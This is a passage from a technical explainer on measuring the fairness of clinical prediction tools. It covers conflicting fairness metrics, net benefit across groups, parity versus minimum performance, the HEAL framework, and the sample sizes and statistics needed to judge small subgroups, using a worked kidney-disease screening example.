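The first four hold when their values are equal across groups. Calibration within groups holds when the statement is true in every group at every value of p. Subgroup net benefit, explained later in this section along with the weight λ, is a quantity to compare across groups.

Fairness metrics do not have standard names. Chakradeo and colleagues define "predictive rate parity" as equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values across groups. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy. In their preprint, Matos and colleagues use "predictive parity" for positive predictive value in one place, but for false positive rates when describing a study of intensive care patients. A report should therefore give each metric's formula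 next to its name.

Calibration also has two definitions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses the strict one in the table. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that the same score correspond to the same risk in both groups. If everyone with an estimate of 20% had a true risk of 30%, whatever their group, the tool would meet Chouldechova's definition but fail the strict one. The strict definition matters for a health service that acts at an estimated risk of 10%, because that threshold only makes sense if the estimates are right.

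A model can be perfectly calibrated in both groups and still fail predictive parity. Suppose a model flags people whose estimated risk is above 10%. In one group, most flagged people are just above that threshold and their estimates average 15%, while in the other group the flagged people's estimates average 40%. If the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, the positive predictive values will be 15% and 40%.

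These definitions are for yes-or-no outcomes and need extending for a tool that sorts people into, for example, no disease, early disease and advanced disease. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends predictive parity to such tools by requiring each label to be equally reliable in every group. It also points out that a model always satisfies metrics of this type if it perfectly reproduces the recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, enforcing the metric may perpetuate the bias.

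### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose the kidney disease is twice as common in group B as in group A, and the tool has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both. The last column shows what would have to change for group B to have the same positive predictive value as group A, with group B's sensitivity still at 80%.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B | Group B with A's predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
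| Have the disease | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and have it | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged but healthy | 180 | 160 | 360 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 50% | 31% |
| Share flagged | 26% | 32% | 52% |

With equal error rates, a flag is much more likely to be right in group B, because more people there have the disease. To remove that difference, the tool would have to flag another 200 healthy people in group B without finding any more cases. The developer could instead improve the tool for group A, but its specificity there would have to rise to 91%.

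Chouldechova derives the formula that links these quantities:

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, the first term differs, so their false positive rates must also differ unless prediction is perfect. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when prevalence differs, but only if the false positive rates are unequal, as in the last column.

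Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a similar conflict arises in the predicted probabilities themselves, before any threshold is applied. They consider three reasonable requirements: calibration within groups, the same average estimate across groups for people with the disease, and the same average estimate across groups for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

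A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated model, the estimates in a group add up to the number of cases. If people with the disease have an average estimate of x and people without it an average of y, then

π × x + (1 − π) × y = π, so y = (1 − x) × π/(1 − π)

Suppose x is 40% in both groups. In group A, with a prevalence of 10%, healthy people must have an average estimate of 6.7%. In group B, with a prevalence of 20%, their average must be 15%. The two averages can be equal only if x is 100% and y is zero. Even coming close to meeting all three requirements takes nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

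These proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer replied that the score had predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

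An evaluator therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and this depends on what happens after a flag. A false positive in court can mean a harsher sentence. For the kidney tool, a false positive means an unnecessary blood test, while a missed case can mean years without treatment. This makes a gap in sensitivity more worrying than an equal gap in specificity.

### What the review recommends

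Matos and colleagues give each metric one of three ratings: "recommended if" certain conditions hold, "use with caution" or "inadvisable". The ratings for the best-known metrics are:

| Metric | Rating | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Suitable only if the groups should have the same risk and the threshold is relevant |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended if | The medically relevant factor explains all real differences and does not interact with the sensitive attribute |
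| AUROC parity | Recommended if | A calibration metric accompanies it |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Its definition leaves the calculation open; add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report sensitivity together with specificity |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Report positive and negative predictive values together |
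| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two error rates into one number |
| Gap in overall accuracy | Inadvisable | It counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if | The main benefit lies in true negatives |

The preprint accepts both parts of equalised odds separately, but the rating reflects its objection to merging them. A combined gap of five percentage points could mean more missed cases or more false alarms, and a reader needs to know which.

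Matos and colleagues consider calibration desirable in principle but give it only a cautious rating. Several calibration metrics sort people into bands of similar risk, and the result can change with the choice of bands. Some also penalise overestimates and underestimates of risk equally. Plotting estimated against actual risk for each subgroup avoids reducing calibration to a single number.

Demographic parity can still help describe how a model's predictions differ between groups. The preprint cites a study of a model that predicted which of nearly 40,000 American glaucoma patients would need surgery within a year. The share of patients flagged differed between the sexes by 13.4 percentage points when the model did not use sensitive attributes, and by 3.8 points when it did. This suggests that removing sensitive attributes from a model does not guarantee that it will flag similar shares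 of men and women, though it doesn't show which version served patients better.

AUROC parity also needs careful interpretation, even when reported with a calibration plot. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, yet the AUROC was substantially higher for them than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and a second model showed the same pattern. A high AUROC in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model works well for that group.

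The reviewers based the ratings on their own judgement of the literature and ran no simulations to see how the metrics behave. They note that most of the metrics come without confidence intervals, which the next section covers.

### Net benefit in groups with different prevalence

Net benefit combines both kinds of error, using the judgement about harms and benefits that the threshold already contains. The formula is

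net benefit = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

At the kidney tool's threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one case found. For the two groups in the table, the net benefit is:

- Group A: 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.060
- Group B: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 1/9 = 0.142

Group A's net benefit of 0.060 is equivalent to finding 60 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Group B's is more than twice as high, although the tool is equally accurate in both groups. Even a perfect tool could reach only 0.100 in group A, because net benefit can't exceed prevalence. A direct comparison of net benefit between groups therefore reflects how common the disease is more than how fair the tool is.

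One remedy is to compare the tool with what the service could do without it. Inviting nobody has a net benefit of zero. Inviting everybody has a net benefit of zero in group A and 0.111 in group B, where the disease is more common. Compared with the better of these two options, the tool adds 0.060 in group A and 0.031 in group B, so group A gains more from it by this measure.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a different remedy. They point out that the usual formula leaves out a term for the harm of untreated disease. Omitting this term doesn't affect comparisons between two models on the same people, because it is the same for both models, but the term differs between groups. For instance, if the service invited nobody, both groups would have a net benefit of zero, even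 though group B would have twice as many untreated patients.

Subgroup net benefit puts back the term 1 − π, the share of the group without the disease, and adds the ordinary net benefit multiplied by λ. λ measures how much treatment helps, from 0 if it does nothing to 1 if it fully restores a patient to the position of a healthy person. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the treatment's relative risk reduction, the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents.

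Suppose treatment prevents half the harm of kidney disease, so that λ is 0.5. Without the tool, the figures are 0.900 for group A and 0.800 for group B. With it, they are 0.930 and 0.871. Group B is still worse off, but the gap narrows from 0.100 to 0.059.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a diabetes model built from the records of 477,558 UK Biobank participants. The model would refer people with a five-year risk of 15% or more to a lifestyle programme, and λ was 0.58. The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people:

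| Ethnic group | No one referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The gap between the White and Asian groups narrowed by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Without ethnicity, the model underestimated risk for Asian participants and gave them 32 less than it did with ethnicity. These are modest gains in a cohort of unusually healthy volunteers, of whom only 2.1% were Asian and 1.6% Black. The method also needs a value for λ, which could differ between groups, and it can't correct for outcomes that were recorded incorrectly.

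A narrower gap between groups is not enough. In the same study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also simulated referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between the White and Asian groups by 25, but only because it harmed both groups, the White group more.

### Parity or a minimum for every group

The random referrals are an example of levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making results worse for some people without helping anyone else. Critics consider this the main danger of parity, the requirement that groups have equal results. Among the 10,000 adults who had kidney tests, the tool found 65% of women's cases and 77.5% of men's. A developer could achieve equal opportunity by ignoring 50 of the 310 men whom the tool correctly flagged. Sensitivity would then be 65% for both sexes, but no woman would be better off.

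Software that enforces parity can automatically lower sensitivity in the group where it is higher, though no developer would do this on purpose. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains that such software usually looks for the most accurate model among those with equal results across groups. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the software turns some uncertain negatives into positives in the group with lower sensitivity and some uncertain positives into negatives in the other group. Raising the first group to the other's original level would require changing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

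Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit data. Both toolkits reached parity partly by lowering the better-off group's results. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an image recognition study in which most fairness methods lowered average sensitivity for every group. Developers can easily miss these losses because fairness reports often give only the size of the gap between groups.

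A parity requirement could also do harm through how people respond to it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who weigh their patients' interests against the payments they receive for using AI. In this model, requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients even if the groups differ only in the cost of improving the tool for them. The paper presents this theoretical possibility as a different mechanism from those in earlier work on lending.

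Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the health service required a sensitivity of at least 75%, men would already meet it, and the tool would have to detect 60 more of the 600 women with the disease. Making men's results worse would not help meet the minimum. Specificity needs a minimum too, since a tool that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%.

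Matos and colleagues also favour setting a minimum acceptable performance over insisting on parity. They add that the same gap can matter more or less depending on the level of performance. AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, although both gaps are 0.10. A later section explains why even the best possible model can show gaps between groups.

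There are also good arguments for parity. In the kidney example, the tool misses 35% of women's cases and 22.5% of men's, so it would meet a minimum sensitivity of 60% for both sexes, and nobody would have to explain the difference. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and a manufacturer has an interest in a low one. Parity sets the standard at what the tool already achieves for the better-served group, which is harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

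Small gaps may also grow. Matos and colleagues warn that groups that benefit less at first may be the first to suffer as a model ages. They cite a ten-year study of models that predicted complications after surgery at American veterans' hospitals. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, so the gap widened.

The case for parity is strongest when treatment is scarce, because one group's gain is then another's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified in such cases. Accuracy is usually not scarce in this way, since finding a man's kidney disease doesn't stop the tool from finding a woman's, but appointments can be. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a lung cancer screening programme that could scan only 3% of people. Among the best available choices of threshold, the subgroup net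 benefit of the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while the net benefit of the whole population varied by only 0.8. Favouring the most deprived people would therefore have reduced overall net benefit only slightly.

The two approaches can be used together, since a minimum is better for judging whether a tool is good enough to use and a gap is better for detecting problems that need investigating. To guard against levelling down, a report should show each group's results before and after any correction. If a group's results fall, the developer should have to show who gained from the correction.

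### Better performance for those in worse health

Both approaches start from the tool's performance and can ignore how healthy the groups were to begin with. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe a framework from Google that makes existing health differences part of the test. Its name stands for Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the groups and a measure of the tool's performance.
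2. Measure how healthy each group already is.
3. Measure the tool's performance in each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the tool performs better for groups in worse health.

Google tested the HEAL metric on a model that identifies 288 skin conditions from photographs and a short medical history. The researchers used 5,420 cases and counted how often the model's top three suggestions included the diagnosis that a panel of dermatologists thought most likely. They ranked the groups' health using figures such as years of life lost to skin disease. The HEAL score estimates how likely the model is to perform better for groups in worse health, rather than how accurate it is. The score was 80.5% across racial and ethnic groups and 92.1% across the sexes. For skin conditions other than cancer, people aged 70 and over had the worst health, but the model did not perform best for them.

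Matos and colleagues object to HEAL because it can involve difficult ethical trade-offs and because the choice of outside health data can be arbitrary. They call the metric "questionable" in their text but give it the milder rating "use with caution" in their summary table.

Schaekermann and Horn had already dealt with part of the first objection. In their example, two models are both right for 75% of a group in worse health, but the first is right for 70% of a healthier group and the second for 80%. The first model scores higher on HEAL only because it is worse for the healthier group. They therefore recommend adding a rule that no group's results may get worse. *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* (2024), the journal article on the framework, presents HEAL as a complement to other fairness metrics.

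The second objection is harder to answer. Google took its figures from public databases endorsed by the World Health Organization, which makes them credible, but that doesn't settle which figure to use. The case study ranked racial and ethnic groups by years of life lost, but ranked the sexes by a measure that also counts years lived with disability. HEAL also can't show whether a tool will reduce health differences, because that depends on the care people receive before and after using it. Step 2 is probably HEAL's most useful contribution, since any evaluator can report a group's existing health alongside the tool's results for that group without calculating a HEAL score.

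### Comparing free-text answers

A language model that answers health questions doesn't produce a probability or a flag, so someone has to score its answers before comparing groups. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for example, used Gemini to rate the safety of ChatGPT conversations. Real conversations reflect how people in each group write and what they ask. But a group that asks about more dangerous problems may have more high-risk conversations even when the answers are equally good.

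An evaluator can remove that difference by asking the same question several times and changing only the description of the patient, for example from a man to a woman. Any consistent difference in the answers then comes from the description, if the correct advice is the same for both. This method misses problems that arise from how people write, such as in short messages or in a second language, so the two methods complement each other.

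Once the model's answers have a suitable score, the earlier metrics apply. Sensitivity, for example, is the share of patients needing emergency care whom the model tells to seek it, and the evaluator can compare this share between groups. The scorer, whether a person or a model, can also be biased, so clinicians should check a sample of the scores from every group without knowing which group each answer was for.

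### The choice for the kidney tool

For the kidney tool, the outcomes are reliable because all 10,000 adults had tests, and the 10% threshold has a medical rationale. The evaluator can therefore report sensitivity and specificity together, a calibration plot for each group, and net benefit at 10% compared with inviting everybody or nobody. Suppose that before seeing any results, the health service also sets two minimum requirements for every group: a sensitivity of 70%, and a higher net benefit than either simple policy. The results by sex are:

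| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 12% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Net benefit of the tool | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Net benefit of inviting everybody | 0.022 | −0.022 |
| Gain over the better simple policy | 0.036 | 0.042 |

The tool's net benefit is higher for women only because more of them have the disease, and its gain over the better simple policy is larger for men. Both sexes are better off with the tool than with either simple policy, so withdrawing it would help neither. But the tool fails the sensitivity requirement for women. To meet it, the developer would have to get the tool to detect at least 30 more of the 600 women with kidney disease.

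## Working out how many patients each group needs

The kidney tool flagged 390 of the 600 women with the disease, or 65%, which is below the health service's minimum of 70%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 600 cases the 95% confidence interval for women's sensitivity runs from about 61% to 69%, entirely below the minimum. Most groups on an evaluator's list have far fewer cases, and for them the same calculation may not show whether the tool meets the minimum.

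### Counting the cases

Suppose the service extends the test to 20,000 adults, of whom 10% have kidney disease. An ethnic group that makes up 2% of these adults contributes 400 people, 40 of whom have the disease if prevalence is the same. Only those 40 can be used to estimate sensitivity, because it depends only on people who have the disease. The other 360 help to estimate specificity. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of fairness audits on synthetic data, therefore treats the number of cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size when comparing sensitivity.

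If the tool flags 30 of the 40, its estimated sensitivity is 75%, but another 40 cases from the same group might have given 28 or 33. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. If many evaluators each tested a different random sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. For small groups, Wilson's formula works well:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

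Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 30 of 40, the interval is about 60% to 86%, so the tool might be missing anywhere from one case in seven to two in five. If the tool flags four of a group's six cases, the estimate is 67% and the interval is about 30% to 90%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), can fail badly with so few cases. If the tool flagged all six, that formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 61% to 100%.

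The interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were sampled. If the 40 cases are unusually healthy volunteers, or if doctors have missed the hardest cases, the true figure may be well outside it.

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) shows how a few patients can change a result. The researchers tested a training method meant to stop a model from relying on age. Their test set had 154 women, but only nine of those over 50 had diabetes, so detecting one more of them raised sensitivity in that group by 11 percentage points. An ordinary model found five of the nine and the new one found seven, so the 22-point gain came from two women. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data, the new method narrowed the gap between age groups in three, widened it in one and left it unchanged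 in one.

Even large studies can have few cases in most subgroups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mammograms of 45,602 women in London. Even with more than three years of follow-up, only 723 women counted as cancer cases, and 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cases each.

Reporting only the overall result can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose the tool flags 1,600 of the 2,000 people with kidney disease, 40 of whom are in the small group. It could have found all 40 or none of them, and sensitivity for everyone else would be between 80% and 82% either way. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* makes a similar calculation for radiology products. Of the 545 studies it reviewed, only 77 (14%) reported performance by sex, age, or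 race or ethnicity.

### How many cases a precise estimate takes

An evaluator can turn the calculation round and ask how many cases would make the interval narrow enough. To estimate a sensitivity of p to within d on either side, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 80%, a prevalence of 10% and a group that makes up 2% of the population, this gives:

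| Precision wanted | Cases | Group members to test | People to test if the group is not oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 62 | 620 | 31,000 |
| Within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 123,000 |
| Within 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 341,500 |

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases. If the disease is rarer, the service must also test more people to find the same number of cases. At a prevalence of 5%, it would have to test 4,920 members of the group to find 246 cases. The estimated gap between two groups is less certain than either group's own figure because it includes error from both. With 246 cases in each group, the evaluator would know the gap only to within about seven percentage points.

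Calibration often needs more data than sensitivity does. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The simulated model was perfectly calibrated, but among patients with an estimated risk of 90%, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A calibration plot for a subgroup of that size could easily mislead readers in either direction about how good the model is.

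A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its estimates are spread. Their own calculation for the COVID-19 model gave a required sample of 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The method is for a whole study population, so an evaluator who wants equally precise calibration in every subgroup has to repeat it for each one. It can also estimate the precision an existing dataset would give, before anyone pays for access.

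### Enough patients to develop the model

A group can also be too small in the data used to build a model. If the developers had happened to draw a different sample of the same size, the finished model would have given the same patient a somewhat different risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, provide a way to predict how different, before anyone builds the model. For a logistic regression, a standard type of prediction model, the formula is

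variance of a patient's estimated log-odds = (x I⁻¹ x′) / n

In this formula, x is the patient's set of predictor values, I is the information that one average participant contributes and n is the number of participants. Patients with unusual values have a larger numerator, so their estimates are less certain. Because n is separate from the other terms, researchers can try out different sample sizes once they have an assumed model and real or simulated data on the mix of patients they expect.

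The method calculates an uncertainty interval and a probability of misclassification for each patient. The uncertainty interval is the range in which the patient's true risk plausibly lies, given how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The probability of misclassification, which the paper uses to measure classification instability, is the chance that the estimated risk falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

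Riley and colleagues applied this to a model with nine predictors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston. The usual minimum for developing such a model is 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. A patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an uncertainty interval from about 10% to 40%, so at a threshold of 10% some patients would get the wrong decision by chance.

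Surprisingly, the intervals were about as wide for Asian patients as for White patients, 17 percentage points on average. This model did not use ethnicity, so it learned the effect of age or blood pressure from everybody. Once ethnicity became a predictor, the usual minimum rose to 795 patients, and precision differed sharply between groups:

| Group | Average width of uncertainty interval | Average probability of misclassification |
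|---|---|---|
| White | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 35 points | 19% |
| All patients | 17 points | 11% |

The model now has to estimate a separate effect for Asian patients from about 20 people. This problem isn't visible in the figures for all patients, because 72% of the patients are White. Leaving ethnicity out isn't automatically fairer, because the method assumes that the model's form is correct. A model that ignores a real difference between groups can give precise estimates that are wrong for one of them.

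How precise a patient's risk estimate needs to be depends on the threshold for treatment. In a second example, a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the usual minimum sample size was 453 participants. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126, mainly because of a few people with a rare combination of risk factors. With 453 participants, the interval for these people ran from 28% to 70%. All of that range is above the suggested 6% threshold for preventive treatment, so they would get treatment anyway, and Riley and colleagues judged 453 to be enough.

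Two further papers extend the method, one of them to outcomes that occur over time. In that paper, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. The usual minimum sample size was 355 women, but about 920 would be needed to keep uncertainty intervals within 20 percentage points for women whose true risk was 30% or less. At that sample size, the probability of misclassification was 5.9% for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the data, and 3.0% for postmenopausal women, a difference the researchers considered small.

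For outcomes measured on a scale, Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) used the example of children's lung capacity, measured as the volume of air a child can breathe out in one second. The usual minimum was 237 children, but 694 were needed to keep every confidence interval within 0.3 litres. With 654 children, precision was almost identical for girls and boys. These confidence intervals are for the average lung capacity of children of the same age, height and sex. The range for an individual child was about 1.6 litres wide and would stay that wide even with data from 100 million children, because similar children still differ in lung capacity.

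### Gaps that chance creates

Comparing many small groups will almost always show a gap in measured sensitivity, even if there is no true difference. Suppose the kidney tool has a true sensitivity of 80% in ten groups, each with 40 cases. The standard error of each group's result, which measures its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or 6.3 percentage points. For ten groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is about 3.1 standard errors, or 19 points. A report might therefore show sensitivity ranging from 70% to 89% across ethnic groups when the true sensitivity is the same in all of them.

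| Cases in each group | Expected gap, two groups | Expected gap, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 points | 19 points |
| 246 | 3 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 4 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst results, and found that all six exaggerate them. The error is largest when groups are small, so a model can look less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age bands, even if the true differences are the same. A developer might then change a model that didn't need correcting and make it worse for everyone.

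They propose measuring the variance of the groups' results, because the part that comes from chance is easy to calculate and subtract:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

Suppose the ten groups' sensitivities have a variance of 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Chance alone contributes 0.8 × 0.2/40 = 0.0040. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 0.0005, or a standard deviation of about two points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the evaluator reports zero.

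The corrected figure needs its own interval, but the usual method, bootstrapping, gives the wrong one. Bootstrapping draws many new samples at random from the people in the data and recalculates the result each time. The original sample already contains chance variation, and resampling adds roughly the same amount again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original correction from each bootstrap result to get what they call the double-corrected estimate.

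They tested it on 100 simulated groups of about 50 people each, all with the same true performance. The 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction missed the true value in all 1,000 simulations, while the double-corrected intervals contained it in more than 99%. When true performance differed between groups, the double-corrected intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of simulations, compared with 10% to 15% for the uncorrected intervals.

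The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. For a model that predicts income from US census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated a clear difference in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, whereas the double-corrected intervals included zero. But a variance doesn't show which group a model works badly for, so it should be reported alongside the separate results for each group.

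Each extra significance test also adds to the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each result must reach the 0.25% level. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses this correction because its automatic search compares many groups.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find. In a group with 40 cases, the observed gap from everyone else must be about 13 points to be significant in a single test, and about 19 points after correcting for 20 comparisons. A strict correction suits an open-ended search. For a short list of groups fixed in advance, an evaluator hides less by reporting every group's interval and the number of comparisons.

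### "No significant difference" is not evidence of fairness

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 70% in the group with 40 cases and 80% in everyone else. A standard test will find a significant difference only if the tool flags 26 or fewer of the 40 cases, which has a probability of about 30%. About seven in ten evaluations would therefore find no significant difference, even though the tool misses cases 1.5 times as often in this group. The true gap would have to be about 20 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This gap is called the minimum detectable effect.

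Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the "no-power" zone. In their example, a system turns down 90% of all applicants. Even if it turns down every member of a group, the group needs at least 35 members before a test can show that the system puts it at a disadvantage. A system that treated the group the same as everyone else would still turn down all 35 about 2.5% of the time.

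Subgroups often have too few patients to analyse. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two types of clinical model rank patients within subgroups. Only 57 of 156 subgroups (36.5%) had enough patients for the comparison, and the subgroup with the largest estimated difference between the models had a very uncertain result.

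This affects the published conclusion of Warren and colleagues' screening study, which compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's AI. Pairs of clinicians settled the cases that needed a further decision. Overall sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI (95% confidence interval from 0.7 lower to 3.2 higher). This is good evidence that sensitivity was not more than five percentage points worse, the margin the researchers had set beforehand.

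Warren and colleagues also reported "no notable differences" between the two arrangements across subgroups, but this is much weaker evidence. Among women with no recorded ethnicity, 83 of whom had cancer, sensitivity was 6.0 points lower with the AI, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 higher. The AI may have made no difference to sensitivity in this group, or it may have lowered it by more than twice what the margin allowed. They acknowledge that the small numbers limit what they can conclude.

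An ordinary significance test treats a system as fair unless the data show otherwise, which favours a developer who tests few people. In equivalence testing, the developer must instead show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance set in advance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this approach for companies' pricing systems, with a third result, "Insufficient Information", when the interval is too wide to decide either way. In health care, *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how the company uses a tolerance band to compare error rates in software that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatment.

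A group with 40 cases could never pass with a tolerance of five points, because the interval for its gap is about 25 points wide. It has a better chance with a minimum level of performance. The evaluator checks where each group's interval lies in relation to the kidney tool's minimum sensitivity of 70%:

| Group | Flagged / cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first 10,000 adults | 310 / 400 | 77.5% (73% to 81%) | Meets the minimum |
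| Women, first 10,000 adults | 390 / 600 | 65% (61% to 69%) | Falls short |
| Group with 40 cases | 30 / 40 | 75% (60% to 86%) | Not enough information |
| Group with six cases | 4 / 6 | 67% (30% to 90%) | Not enough information |

The third group's estimate is above the 70% minimum, but the tool would have to flag at least 34 of the 40 cases for the whole interval to be above it. If the tool's true sensitivity were 80%, it would have only a 29% chance of doing so. The group would need about 153 cases to raise that chance to 80%. If the true sensitivity were 75%, the group would need about 640 cases, because 75% is closer to the minimum. A group with eight cases or fewer can't meet the requirement even if the tool flags all of them.

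### Finding more cases

Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. To get 246 cases from the 2% group, the service could test 2,460 of its members and 17,540 other people, instead of 123,000 people chosen at random. The group would then make up 12.3% of the sample, so overall results would need reweighting. If sensitivity were 60% in the group and 80% elsewhere, the unweighted overall sensitivity would be 77.5%, but the true value would be 79.6%.

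Oversampling in the data used to build a model causes a similar problem. The model's overall risk estimates will no longer fit the target population, so Riley and colleagues advise recalibrating them.

The service also has to know who belongs to the group before sending invitations, and this is often recorded incorrectly. Too few members may agree to be tested. In a service with 300,000 registered adults, the group has 6,000 members, so testing 2,460 of them would mean persuading 41% to come in. UK Biobank persuaded 5.5% of the people it invited. Asking so much of a small community is hard to justify unless its members have agreed that the question matters.

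Pooling data from several sites means each one needs to test fewer people. Six services that each test 20,000 people would have about 240 cases between them, but they would need data-sharing agreements, the same kidney tests and the same definition of the group, all of which take time. The pooled figure can also hide differences between sites. If sensitivity were 90% in three of the services and 60% in the other three, the average of 75% would be wrong for all six. The report should give each site's result as well, although with 40 cases per site those results will vary a good deal by chance.

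Recruiting for longer is simpler but slow. At 20,000 tests a year, the group would supply 40 cases a year, so reaching 246 would take just over six years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the tool, and the results would describe a mixture of versions. Meanwhile, the service would have to decide whether to use the tool for people in the group without knowing how well it works for them.

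Whichever method the service chooses, it should allow for people whose results will be missing. If it expects one in five to have no usable blood test, it needs to recruit 3,075 members of the group to end up with 2,460. Recruiting extra people restores the sample size, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the people with missing results differ from the rest.

Adding patients from hospital kidney clinics would be quicker than any of these, but it would overestimate the tool's sensitivity. The tool is for people without a diagnosis, and patients who already have one tend to have clearer signs of disease.

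The service can test fewer people if it only needs to show that the tool's sensitivity is above the 70% minimum. If the true sensitivity is 80%, this takes about 153 cases, which means testing 1,530 members of the group instead of 2,460. Even that is impossible for a group with only a few hundred members in the whole country, so the evaluator will have to borrow information from other groups, as a later section explains.

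## Evaluating combinations of attributes

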